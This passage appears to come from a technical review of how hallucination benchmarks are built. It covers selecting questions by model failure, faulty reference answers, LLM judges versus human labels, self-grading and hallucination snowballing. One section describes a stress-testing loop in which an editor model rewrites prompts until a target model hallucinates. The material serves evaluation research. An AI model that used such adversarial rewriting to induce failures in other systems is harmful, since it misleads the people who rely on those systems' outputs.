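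The filtering made the largest GPT-3 look less truthful than it was, but it did not create the study's best-known result, that larger models were generally less truthful. Over all 817 questions, the largest GPT-3 scores 0.209 and the next largest 0.236. On the unfiltered questions, the largest scores higher, at 0.284 against 0.258, although a gap that small could be chance. The smallest GPT-3 still scores well above both on those questions, at 0.378. The GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used in the filtering, shows the same trend, falling from 0.384 for its smallest model to 0.287 for its largest.

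### Chance failures and lasting gaps

A model used to select a benchmark's questions scores low on them because it was unlucky on some and is usually wrong on the others. Asking the questions again removes only the effect of bad luck. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 500, so that it scores about 50% overall. If a builder asks every question once and keeps the failures, the benchmark will contain about 50 questions from the first group, where the model was unlucky, and about 450 from the second.

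The model scores 0% on the answers used for selection, because only the questions it got wrong were kept. If it answers the 500 kept questions again, it will get 45 of the first group and 45 of the second right, or 18%. The score rises through regression to the mean, since some questions were kept because the model was unlucky on them, and it is unlikely to be as unlucky again. But 18% is still far below 50%, because most of the kept questions are ones that the model is bad at. An equally good model whose strong and weak questions are unrelated to these would score 50% on the same set.

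A builder should never report a model's score from the answers used to select the questions, and using fresh answers does not make the comparison fair either. TruthfulQA's published scores come from fresh answers, so the 14-point loss in the table already accounts for any points the model regained by answering again.

How much this upsets a ranking depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 language models and four existing datasets. Two datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The researchers used a filter called AFLite, in which a partly trained model converts each item into a list of numbers. In each round, many simple classifiers learn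 to predict the answers from those numbers, and the filter drops the items that enough of the classifiers get right. The researchers ran the filter with each of the 18 models, then scored separately trained versions of all 18 on the remaining items.

The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking also depended on which model was used to filter. A model usually fell several places on the set it had been used to filter, and it never rose. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

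Phang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the instability is noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The model used to select the items always falls, which is harder to attribute to noise.

Phang and colleagues found the same sign in ANLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to make a particular model fail. In the second and third rounds of writing, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which later scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. Even a model with no relevant ability would score about at chance by guessing. Phang and colleagues draw only weak conclusions from the ANLI results because just two of their models had been used to write the items. Their models are also much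 smaller than today's, and none of the tasks is about hallucination, so the effect may differ in size for current hallucination benchmarks.

### SimpleQA: at least one wrong answer out of four

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. An answer counts as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "hallucination" here means an incorrect answer in this sense. Declining to answer counts as "not attempted".

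Human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote each question and its reference answer and supplied a link to a supporting web page. They then marked the answers of four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the annotator had to write a new question. For most of the work, all four were GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one with GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier.

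This rule is looser than it may sound because it rejects only the questions that all four models answer correctly. If each model were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would reject 13% of the questions. At 90%, it would reject 66%. GPT-4 models from different dates probably fail on many of the same questions, which would make the rejected share larger.

GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions in the finished SimpleQA set correctly. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models to check whether the questions were hard only for GPT-4o. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the questions are probably hard for frontier models in general.

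That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o may still be unfair. Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-4o on 38.0%. GPT-4o might have done better or worse relative to Claude on the questions that the rule rejected, but nobody outside the project can check, because SimpleQA, unlike TruthfulQA, has no unfiltered part.

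The team took more care over the reference answers. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers agreed. Each question also needed sources from at least two different websites, and the second annotator had to confirm that it had only one answer, which would not change over time.

A third annotator then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set. An automated grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The team read all 56 and found that the grader was mistaken about 15, while 7 were incomplete and 6 contradicted the annotator's own source. The other 28 revealed faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions, reputable sources that disagreed, and questions with more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the same exhibition in two different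 years. Wei and colleagues estimate from this that around 3% of the benchmark is faulty. The estimate assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, and it would miss any case in which all three annotators relied on the same mistaken web page.

### Why selection concentrates faulty reference answers

A model that answers correctly will seem to fail if the reference answer is wrong. Selection by failure keeps such questions and discards many of the sound ones, so the faulty share goes up. Let e be the share of faulty references among the candidate questions, and a the model's accuracy on the sound ones. If a faulty reference always counts as a failure, the builder keeps all of the faulty questions, a share e of the candidates. Of the sound questions, the builder keeps those the model gets wrong, a share (1 − e)(1 − a). The faulty share of the kept set is then

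e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Faulty share after selection | a = 40% | a = 70% | a = 90% | a = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 33.6% |
| e = 2% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| e = 5% | 8.1% | 14.9% | 34.5% | 72.5% |

Keeping only the questions that a model got wrong raises the share with faulty reference answers. The increase is small with a weak model but can spoil the set with a strong one. If 2% of the references are faulty and the model is right 98% of the time, about half of the selected questions test only whether the model shares the builder's mistake. The same pool of questions therefore becomes a worse source of hard items as models improve.

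TruthfulQA was fairly safe in this respect, because the model used to select its questions was wrong so often. Lin and colleagues asked an outsider to pick the true answer from a pair for each of 100 questions, and the outsider disagreed with their labels on 7%. Taking into account the outsider's own mistakes and a similar check with a second person, they estimate that readers would dispute 2% to 6% of their evaluations. They reworded 43 questions as a result.

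The assumption that a faulty reference always counts as a failure is too strong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for mislabelled and badly written questions in several popular benchmarks. In four of them, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for frontier models. Models must therefore give the expected answer to some faulty questions, perhaps because they guess what an ambiguous question means or because they have learned the same mistake. If only half of the faulty references count as failures, the 16.9% in the table becomes 9.3%.

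The best direct measurements come from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined benchmarks built from images that models misclassify, and found that label errors accumulate along a predictable curve. Of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from the large collection ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. ImageNet-A was also built from images that a model got wrong, but its label error rate is about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's own 11.1%. Screens like ImageNet-A's, which let the model choose from only some of the possible classes, concentrate errors less than the curve predicts. The curve therefore shows what can happen, but a builder still has to check the actual set.

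Experiments by Phang and colleagues support this. Five annotators had labelled each item in both sentence datasets, and they had agreed less about the items that stronger models selected. The researchers could not tell whether the selected items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They note that disputed items can still be useful if a test scores models against the whole spread of human opinion, but a test with a single reference answer cannot do that.

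### What SimpleQA Verified removed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to create *SimpleQA Verified*. They wanted to fix incorrect labels, redundant questions and an uneven mix of topics.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 |
| Publisher restricts AI developers' use of its pages | 809 |
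| Balance of answer types and topics | 637 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflict | 145 |
| Solved by all the selecting models | 73 |

Most of these removals were made for reasons other than wrong answers. For example, SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which gave a lot of weight to one narrow kind of knowledge.

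The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions are the ones relevant to faulty references. They make up 11.9% of the 1,218 questions that remained when Haas and colleagues checked for them, about four times the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Selection explains some of the increase. In earlier steps, when Haas and colleagues had to choose among questions, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. These steps kept about 40% of the questions, so even if every faulty question had survived, their share would have risen only from 3% to 7.4%. The rest of the increase must come from a stricter check, which used search-equipped models as well as the original web pages, or from an original estimate that was too low.

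The revised version of SimpleQA also corrects some answers and changes how numbers are graded. The reference answer for the length of a 1989 cycle race was 105 km, and the revised version accepts 103 to 107 km. Rewriting the numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 without removing any questions, because answers that had been marked wrong over rounding now counted as correct. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

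Cleaning had made the benchmark easier, so Haas and colleagues again selected for questions that models got wrong, discarding 73 questions that all the selecting models had answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 55.6. The final results may still show the effect on the selecting models. GPT-4o, the only one of the three in the published table, scores 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of the selecting Claude model, lose 4.0 and 4.4 points. These are the only three statistically significant losses among the 13 models tested. DeepSeek R1, which was slightly behind Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA, is five points ahead on SimpleQA Verified.

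This is consistent with a penalty for the selecting models and their relatives, but it doesn't prove there is one. The mix of topics changed at the same time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor of the third selecting model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

### Rewriting a prompt until one model fails

Builders can also change the questions instead of choosing among them. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a prompt that includes a source text and search for a version that makes a particular model hallucinate. The target model answers the prompt. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it hallucinates and explains the score. A third model, the editor, uses all this to rewrite the prompt, and the cycle repeats. From the second round on, the target also receives the criticism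 of its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less. The search stops when the score drops twice in a row or the rounds reach a set limit, and Lee and colleagues keep the prompt whose answer scored highest.

In the main experiment, Mistral-7B was both target and editor, and Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. Lee and colleagues ran the search twice on each of 500 starting prompts, once for additions unsupported by the source and once for misreadings and reasoning errors. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported additions and from 29 to 79 for misreadings and reasoning errors. Of the 1,000 final answers, 75.6% scored at least 80.

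To see whether these prompts work on other models, they gave 200 of them, without further editing, to four more models. The prompts seemed about equally hard for all five models, including Mistral-7B. Between 107 and 114 of the 200 reached a score of 80 on each model, but these were largely different prompts from one model to the next. The rank correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.19, where 0 means no relation. Only 20 prompts reached 80 on all five models, compared with about 11 expected if the models had failed independently at these rates.

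Low correlations do not prove that each model has its own weaknesses, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt on another day and the judge's scores contain errors. Lee and colleagues do not report how well a model's scores on individual prompts agree between two runs, which would show how high the correlations could have been.

The result for Mistral-7B itself suggests that chance played a part. Only 107 of the 200 prompts (53.5%) reached 80 in the transfer test, compared with 75.6% of the full 1,000 at selection. Lee and colleagues do not say whether Mistral-7B answered the prompts again. If it did, some of the drop is the recovery described above, because the search keeps the highest of several scores, which favours unlucky answers and overly harsh judgements. The transfer test also omitted the criticism from earlier rounds, and this may have changed Mistral-7B's answers.

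Lee and colleagues had people check the judge. An expert in language processing independently scored 50 of the final answers and came within 10 points of the judge on 45. The judge had given 41 answers a score of at least 80, and the expert did the same for 35 of them. Crowd workers found the judge's explanations correct and complete in 18 of 20 cases for errors of reasoning and 19 of 20 for unsupported additions. These samples are small, but they support the judge's high scores reasonably well.

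The prompts themselves did worse in an expert audit of 50. The source text still contained the answer to 43, but only 35 were both answerable and free of requests for information beyond the source. The other 15 asked for something a faithful model could not fully supply. Much like faulty references, such prompts make failures less informative. A model can still respond well by saying that the source does not contain the information, but a failure means less than it would on a fair question. Of 219 prompts that passed a stricter, model-assisted validity check, 89 still drew an answer with an unsupported claim. The method therefore does find real failures, but at a lower rate than the judge's scores alone suggest.

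### The case for selecting by failure

The main argument for this kind of selection is that it leaves people fewer references to check. Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidate questions, 2% of them with faulty references, and a model that is right on 90% of the sound ones. Under the formula's assumption, selection leaves 1,180 questions, including all 200 faulty ones, so people have to check 1,180 references instead of 10,000. Selection raises the share of faulty questions, but it also makes them quicker to find, as long as the careful checking comes afterwards. SimpleQA followed this order, and its second annotator answered only questions that had already passed the failure rule.

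Hard questions also reveal differences between models. If two models both answer the same 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, those questions don't affect the difference in their error counts. A builder can drop them and keep every question that at least one of the two got wrong without changing that difference. Keeping only the questions that one particular model got wrong can change it. The last step of SimpleQA Verified is close to the first, fairer method, because it dropped only questions that all the selecting models had solved. However, this protects only the comparison among those models, and the earlier steps had favoured questions that all three failed.

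Other models often fail on the questions selected this way too. On 83% of TruthfulQA's questions, at least two of four models, each the largest in its family, gave a false and informative answer, although only one of the four had been used to select questions. Benchmark builders still use the method. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions that reflect what many users want to know, filtered to keep only those that remained challenging for models.

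As with TRIVIA+, the error rate on such a set doesn't show how often a model errs in ordinary use. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA incorrectly, but the annotators had removed the questions that all four of their models answered correctly. Lee and colleagues likewise say that their prompts measure vulnerability under pressure, not prevalence. For comparing models, Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of them and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that selected it. An unfiltered part, like TruthfulQA's 380 questions, also helps readers estimate how much the filtering lowered the selecting model's score.

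## Self-grading compared with human labels on 900 answers

To find out how many hallucinations a model misses when it grades its own answers, someone has to label every answer, including the ones the model accepts. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, did this at the University of Helsinki. They randomly chose 300 questions, about a third each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer them.

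Seven judges then labelled the 900 answers. Two of them, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had written some of the answers, so the study includes two cases of self-grading. The other five, which had written none, were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model.

One person also labelled all 900 answers, comparing each with the reference answer and, if that did not settle the matter, consulting Wikipedia or searching the web. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 1 is full agreement. The first annotator found hallucinations in 134 of Llama's 300 answers (44.7%), 114 of Gemma's (38.0%) and 153 of Mistral's (51.0%). These labels allow a direct count of each judge's false negatives.

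### What the judges were shown

Self-grading can mean asking a model to judge its own answer from memory or giving it the correct answer to compare with. The appendix to the Helsinki study shows that its judges had the reference answer. Their instructions asked for a label and a confidence figure, with no explanation.

The instructions do not identify the model that wrote each answer, so Llama could not tell from them when it was grading its own work. The paper does not print the message that carried each question and answer. It also describes no search tool, so a judge apparently had to check any detail missing from the reference against its own knowledge, while the human annotators could look it up.

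Like the self-check in C-FAITH, this is a fairly easy form of self-grading, because the judge can compare the answer with supplied facts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would do without a reference, where they would have to find the error using the same knowledge that produced it.

### A correct answer with a true detail added

A judge with a reference answer can apply either of two criteria. Reference faithfulness requires the reference to support everything in the answer. Factual correctness requires only that the answer contain no false claim, whether or not the reference mentions it. Valjakka and colleagues define both with formulas that give 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a sound answer:

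y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

In these formulas, a is the model's answer, R is the set of reference answers, and c is a claim in a. The sign ⊨ means "supports" and ⊭ means "does not support". The first formula gives 1 if the answer contains at least one claim that R does not support. The second gives 1 if the answer contains a claim that R contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

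One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This is true, but the reference does not mention Victoria. The other answers in the table are invented for comparison.

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
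| Melbourne | Sound | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The criteria disagree only on the second answer. A true reference cannot support a false claim, so if the reference is true, a judge that applied reference faithfulness perfectly would catch every factual error. Its only mistakes would be false positives on correct answers that include details not in the reference.

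One automatic labeller in the study comes close to this. It is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and it checked whether each answer followed from the reference. On Llama's answers, it missed one of the 134 hallucinations and labelled 155 of the 166 sound answers as hallucinations.

Neither criterion is right for every purpose. Valjakka and colleagues point out that faithfulness is often what matters when a model summarizes a document or answers from retrieved text. They object to benchmarks that claim to measure factual correctness but use labels based on reference faithfulness. Their own human labels follow the factual criterion, so all the errors reported below are judged by that criterion.

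### Changing the criterion in the prompt

Each judge labelled the answers for both faithfulness and factual correctness. The faithfulness prompt instructed the judge to treat any claim the reference did not support as a hallucination. The factual-correctness prompt explained that a claim missing from the reference is not thereby contradicted by it, and included a short series of yes-or-no questions to work through. The table shows the results on Llama's 300 answers.

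| Judge | False positives, faithfulness prompt | False negatives, faithfulness prompt | False positives, factual prompt | False negatives, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 1 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58 | 13 | 23 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 12 | 42 | 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52 | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B (own answers) | 59 | 36 | 13 | 85 |

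GPT-5.4 changed the most. Under the faithfulness prompt, it labelled two thirds of Llama's sound answers as hallucinations and flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer false positives with the same prompt, so it seems to have applied the instruction more loosely. The study does not explain why two strong models differed so much, but a benchmark builder cannot assume that a capable judge will apply the intended criterion.

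The two prompts also differ in length and layout. To separate the effects of these differences from that of the criterion, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one, then had GPT-5-mini grade the 900 answers with all four prompts. Agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.41 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 for the structured one, compared with 0.71 for the short factual prompt and 0.74 for the structured one. The criterion therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, at least for this judge.

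Another experiment tested whether added details cause the false positives. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators considered sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer. It could remove words but not change or reorder them. People then checked the shortened answers and discarded two that no longer contained the core answer. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

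With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 73 of the original answers (52.9%) as hallucinations but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Its verdict changed from hallucination to sound on 45 answers and the other way on 4.

This is good evidence that the extra material causes many of the false positives, but it does not show how. The shortened answers contain fewer unsupported claims, but they are also shorter, and the judges agree with people less often on long answers in general. Some of the 32 remaining false positives may still contain extra details, because the people checking the deletions looked only at whether the core answer was intact.

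Every judge missed more hallucinations with the factual prompt than with the faithfulness prompt, on every generator's answers, which matters for screening. Over all 900 answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 with the faithfulness prompt, including 397 of the 401 hallucinations. With the factual prompt, it flagged 430, including 354 hallucinations. The factual prompt is clearly better for a builder who wants final labels. But if experts will read the flagged answers anyway, the faithfulness prompt catches 43 more hallucinations and gives them 348 more answers to read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much expert time costs. With GPT-5.4 and the faithfulness prompt, the builder might almost as well have people read all 900 answers.

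### Each judge as a pre-screen

Valjakka and colleagues studied labels, but their published error counts also show how well each judge would work as a pre-screen. The recall figures in the table are calculated from those counts, using the factual-correctness prompt.

| Judge (recall, %) | Llama's 134 hallucinations | Gemma's 114 | Mistral's 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87 | 82 | 87 |
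| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| GPT-5-nano | 79 | 78 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 69 | 66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 67 (own answers) | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37 (own answers) | 49 | 24 |

When Llama grades its own 300 answers, it flags 62. Of these, 49 contain hallucinations, so it catches 37% of the 134 answers that do. Experts who read only the flagged answers would miss the other 85, which make up 36% of the 238 answers that Llama accepts. Claude Opus 4.7 flags 133 of the same 300 answers and catches 116 of the 134 with hallucinations (87%). About 11% of the answers it accepts contain a hallucination.

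This is barely visible in precision, which is 79% for Llama grading its own answers and 87% for Claude grading its own. The highest precision for any pair of judge and generator is 95%, for Llama grading Mistral's answers. Llama flags only 38 of those answers, 36 of them correctly, and misses the other 117 hallucinations.

Llama's flags rank the three generators in the reverse of the order given by the human labels. Llama flags 13% of Mistral's answers, 21% of its own and 22% of Gemma's, whereas the human labels put Gemma lowest at 38% and Mistral highest at 51%. The gap between 21% and 22% is too small to mean much, but Mistral's move from worst under the human labels to best under Llama's flags is large enough to matter. Claude's flags give the same order as the human labels.

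The figures for the best judges are less certain than those for Llama, because they depend on one annotator's labels. The two annotators disagreed on 9.7% of the answers they both labelled. Claude disagreed with the first annotator only slightly more often, on 12.4% of all 900 answers, so some of its apparent misses may be the annotator's mistakes. Llama disagreed with the annotator on 33% of its own answers, which is far too many for human error to explain.

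Answer length also affected agreement with the annotator. The generators were limited to 96 or 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and 258 of the 900 answers were cut off at that limit. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 20–23% of the cut-off ones. The second annotator also agreed somewhat less with the first on cut-off answers. These recall figures therefore depend on the mix of short and long answers, and a judge will probably do worse in a project that collects long ones.

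### Is Llama lenient towards itself?

The judges behind the 37% and the 87% differ both in ability and in whether they wrote the answers. Llama-3-8B is a much weaker model than Claude Opus 4.7. Only small models graded themselves in this study, and the strong judges wrote none of the answers. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that models overlook their own errors.

Llama and Gemma, which are similar in size, each catch a smaller share of their own hallucinations than of the other's. Llama catches 37% of its own and 49% of Gemma's, while Gemma catches 67% of its own and 72% of Llama's. This seems at first to support the idea of leniency.

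Mistral's answers do not fit this pattern. Llama catches only 24% of Mistral's hallucinations and Gemma catches 60%, and both catch a larger share of their own. Gemma's three figures are close enough that the differences could be due to chance.

Qwen is a useful comparison because it is also a small model but wrote none of the answers. Its recall is 74% on Llama's hallucinations, 69% on Gemma's and 66% on Mistral's. Gemma's recall is lower by 2, 3 and 6 points respectively, and Llama's by 37, 20 and 42. A model that graded itself leniently should fall furthest behind Qwen on its own answers, but Gemma and Llama both fall furthest behind on Mistral's.

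This does not prove that Llama grades its own answers the same way as other models' answers. Mistral's answers might be especially hard for Llama to grade for another reason, such as their greater length, and this could hide a real effect of authorship. Valjakka and colleagues mark the self-grading rows in their tables and do not base their main conclusions on them. Separating the effect of authorship from that of ability requires experiments that hold one of them fixed.

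Llama's recall depends more clearly on the prompt than on who wrote the answer. With the faithfulness prompt, Llama catches 73% of its own hallucinations, 75% of Gemma's and 72% of Mistral's. Switching to the factual prompt halves its recall on its own answers.

Llama seemed able to follow the factual prompt, since all seven judges passed a check of six simple cases, including one correct answer with a true detail added and one with a false detail added. Valjakka and colleagues suggest that small models apply the rule less reliably to realistic answers. This may be because the prompt allows only a label and a confidence figure, so a small model has to work through up to four questions without writing any of them down. The shorter factual prompt might have suited Llama better, but the researchers tried it only with GPT-5-mini.

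Avoiding self-grading is therefore not enough when building a benchmark. Using Llama to screen Mistral's answers would avoid self-grading but still miss three quarters of the hallucinations. Gemma catches 67% when screening its own answers, while Llama catches 49% as an outside judge. It is safer to measure a judge's recall on a small sample of fully labelled answers, using the exact prompt that the project will use.

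### Labels from word overlap

Builders can also label answers without a judge, by how many words they share with the reference. Valjakka and colleagues cite four papers on hallucination detectors that did this with ROUGE-L, counting an answer as correct if it scored above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of this sequence by the answer's length to get P, and by the reference's length to get Q. The score is 2PQ / (P + Q).

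This formula penalizes long answers heavily. If the reference is a single word and a correct answer of n words contains it, P is 1/n and Q is 1, so the score is 2 / (n + 1). With a cut-off of 0.3, any correct answer of six words or more counts as a hallucination.

In one example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, in twelve words, that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer is "1813", but the reply scores 0.15. In another example, the model said that a television season had 23 episodes when the reference said 24. This wrong answer scores 0.5 and counts as correct because "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" share one of their two words.

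The researchers compared ROUGE labels with human judgements on 200 answers from Mistral-7B. ROUGE caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini, judging with the reference answer, had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. The researchers chose cases on which ROUGE and the judge often disagreed, so these rates are not typical. In one passage, the researchers write that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, which contradicts the paper's table and abstract.

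A larger comparison in the same paper does not have this problem, though it uses GPT-4o-mini's labels instead of human ones. On NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 real search questions, GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% of Mistral's answers correct, while ROUGE marked 7.8% correct. When the prompt included five worked examples of short answers, the figures were 35.8% and 20.9%. The examples showed Mistral the expected format, which narrowed the gap without increasing the share of answers GPT-4o-mini marked correct.

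Lowering the cut-off makes ROUGE-L miss hallucinations instead of flagging too many answers, so the main type of error depends on the value the builder picks. Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-offs that agreed best with human labels on part of their data and tested them on the rest. The best values were about 0.07 for Llama's and Gemma's answers and 0.03 for Mistral's. At these values, ROUGE-L produced few false positives but caught only 49% of Llama's hallucinations, 60% of Gemma's and 47% of Mistral's. TRIVIA+ used a cut-off of 0.1, which is much closer to these values than to 0.3, but its questions and references are different, so it may have missed a different share of hallucinations.

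Even so, word overlap catches 66 of the 134 hallucinations in Llama's own answers, while Llama's self-grading catches 49. Word overlap also produces more false positives, 25 compared with 13. If experts remove those, a benchmark builder would find more hallucinations by counting shared words than by asking Llama to check its own answers, even when Llama is given the reference answer.

The choice of labels also changes which detectors look best. *The Illusion of Progress* scored several detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, first with labels from ROUGE and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

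| Detector (AUROC) | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer beats every other method, because the labels depend so much on length. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, moves from last of the five with ROUGE labels to first with the judge's. eRank and EigenScore, which analyse a model's internal activations, lose much of their apparent advantage. Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, has the largest drop of the four published methods. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

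In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that automatic measures of hallucination often don't match human judgments. They tested six groups of measures on four datasets and 37 language models. Evaluation by a language model, particularly GPT-4, gave the best overall results.

A judge's labels are still not interchangeable between studies. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, whereas the Helsinki annotators treated "I am not sure" as sound because it makes no false claim. In one of that paper's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B declined 924 of 4,150 questions. Under the Helsinki rule, more than a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations in that experiment would have counted as sound.

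## Experiments on why a model accepts its own errors

The Helsinki results do not show whether models accept their own errors because they wrote them or simply because they are weak judges. Separating the two explanations requires changing the author, the wording or the conversation while keeping the error the same. Several groups have done this, mostly to learn whether models judge competing models fairly, but their estimates of the size of the authorship effect differ.

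### Three explanations and what they predict

A model may accept its own error because it has learned something false. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will write this in an answer and mark it correct when grading.

A model may also have a self-preference, rating its own text higher than the quality warrants. Researchers have proposed two causes. The model may recognise the text as its own, or it may favour any text to which it assigns a high probability.

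The last explanation is commitment. A model writes each word based on everything already in the conversation, so after giving an answer it can go on to support the same claim, even if it would reject that claim in a different conversation.

| Explanation | Another model grades | The authorship is hidden or the answer reworded | Grading starts in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Better, if the new model has not learned the same falsehood | No change | No change |
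| Self-preference | Better | Better | No change |
| Commitment | Better, if it starts without the old conversation | Little change | Better |

Changing the grader can help under all three explanations, so a benchmark builder who gets better results from an outside judge still can't tell which explanation is correct. The other two columns distinguish them. Starting a new conversation takes almost no extra work, and rewording takes one more model call per answer, but dealing with a false belief requires information from outside the model, such as a reference answer.

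The reason a model accepts its own errors also affects the finished benchmark. If the judging model has learned false information, it misses particular errors, which skews the set. Slight leniency towards all of its own text mainly makes the set smaller.

### Answers already in the conversation

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the early evidence that models commit to their initial answers. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified it afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 equals 9677. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no.

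The test used 500 questions each about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly and GPT-4 about 17%. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the incorrect claims in its own justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models often had what they needed to reject a claim they had just made.

These percentages are not estimates of recall in a pre-screen. Besides starting a new session, Zhang and colleagues removed the wrong answer and picked out the one claim to check, whereas a judge in a pre-screen usually has to find the false claim inside a whole answer. All the claims they checked were also false, so a model inclined to say no would have scored well regardless of what it knew.

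Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of the speaker more cleanly. He placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right final answer. He defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

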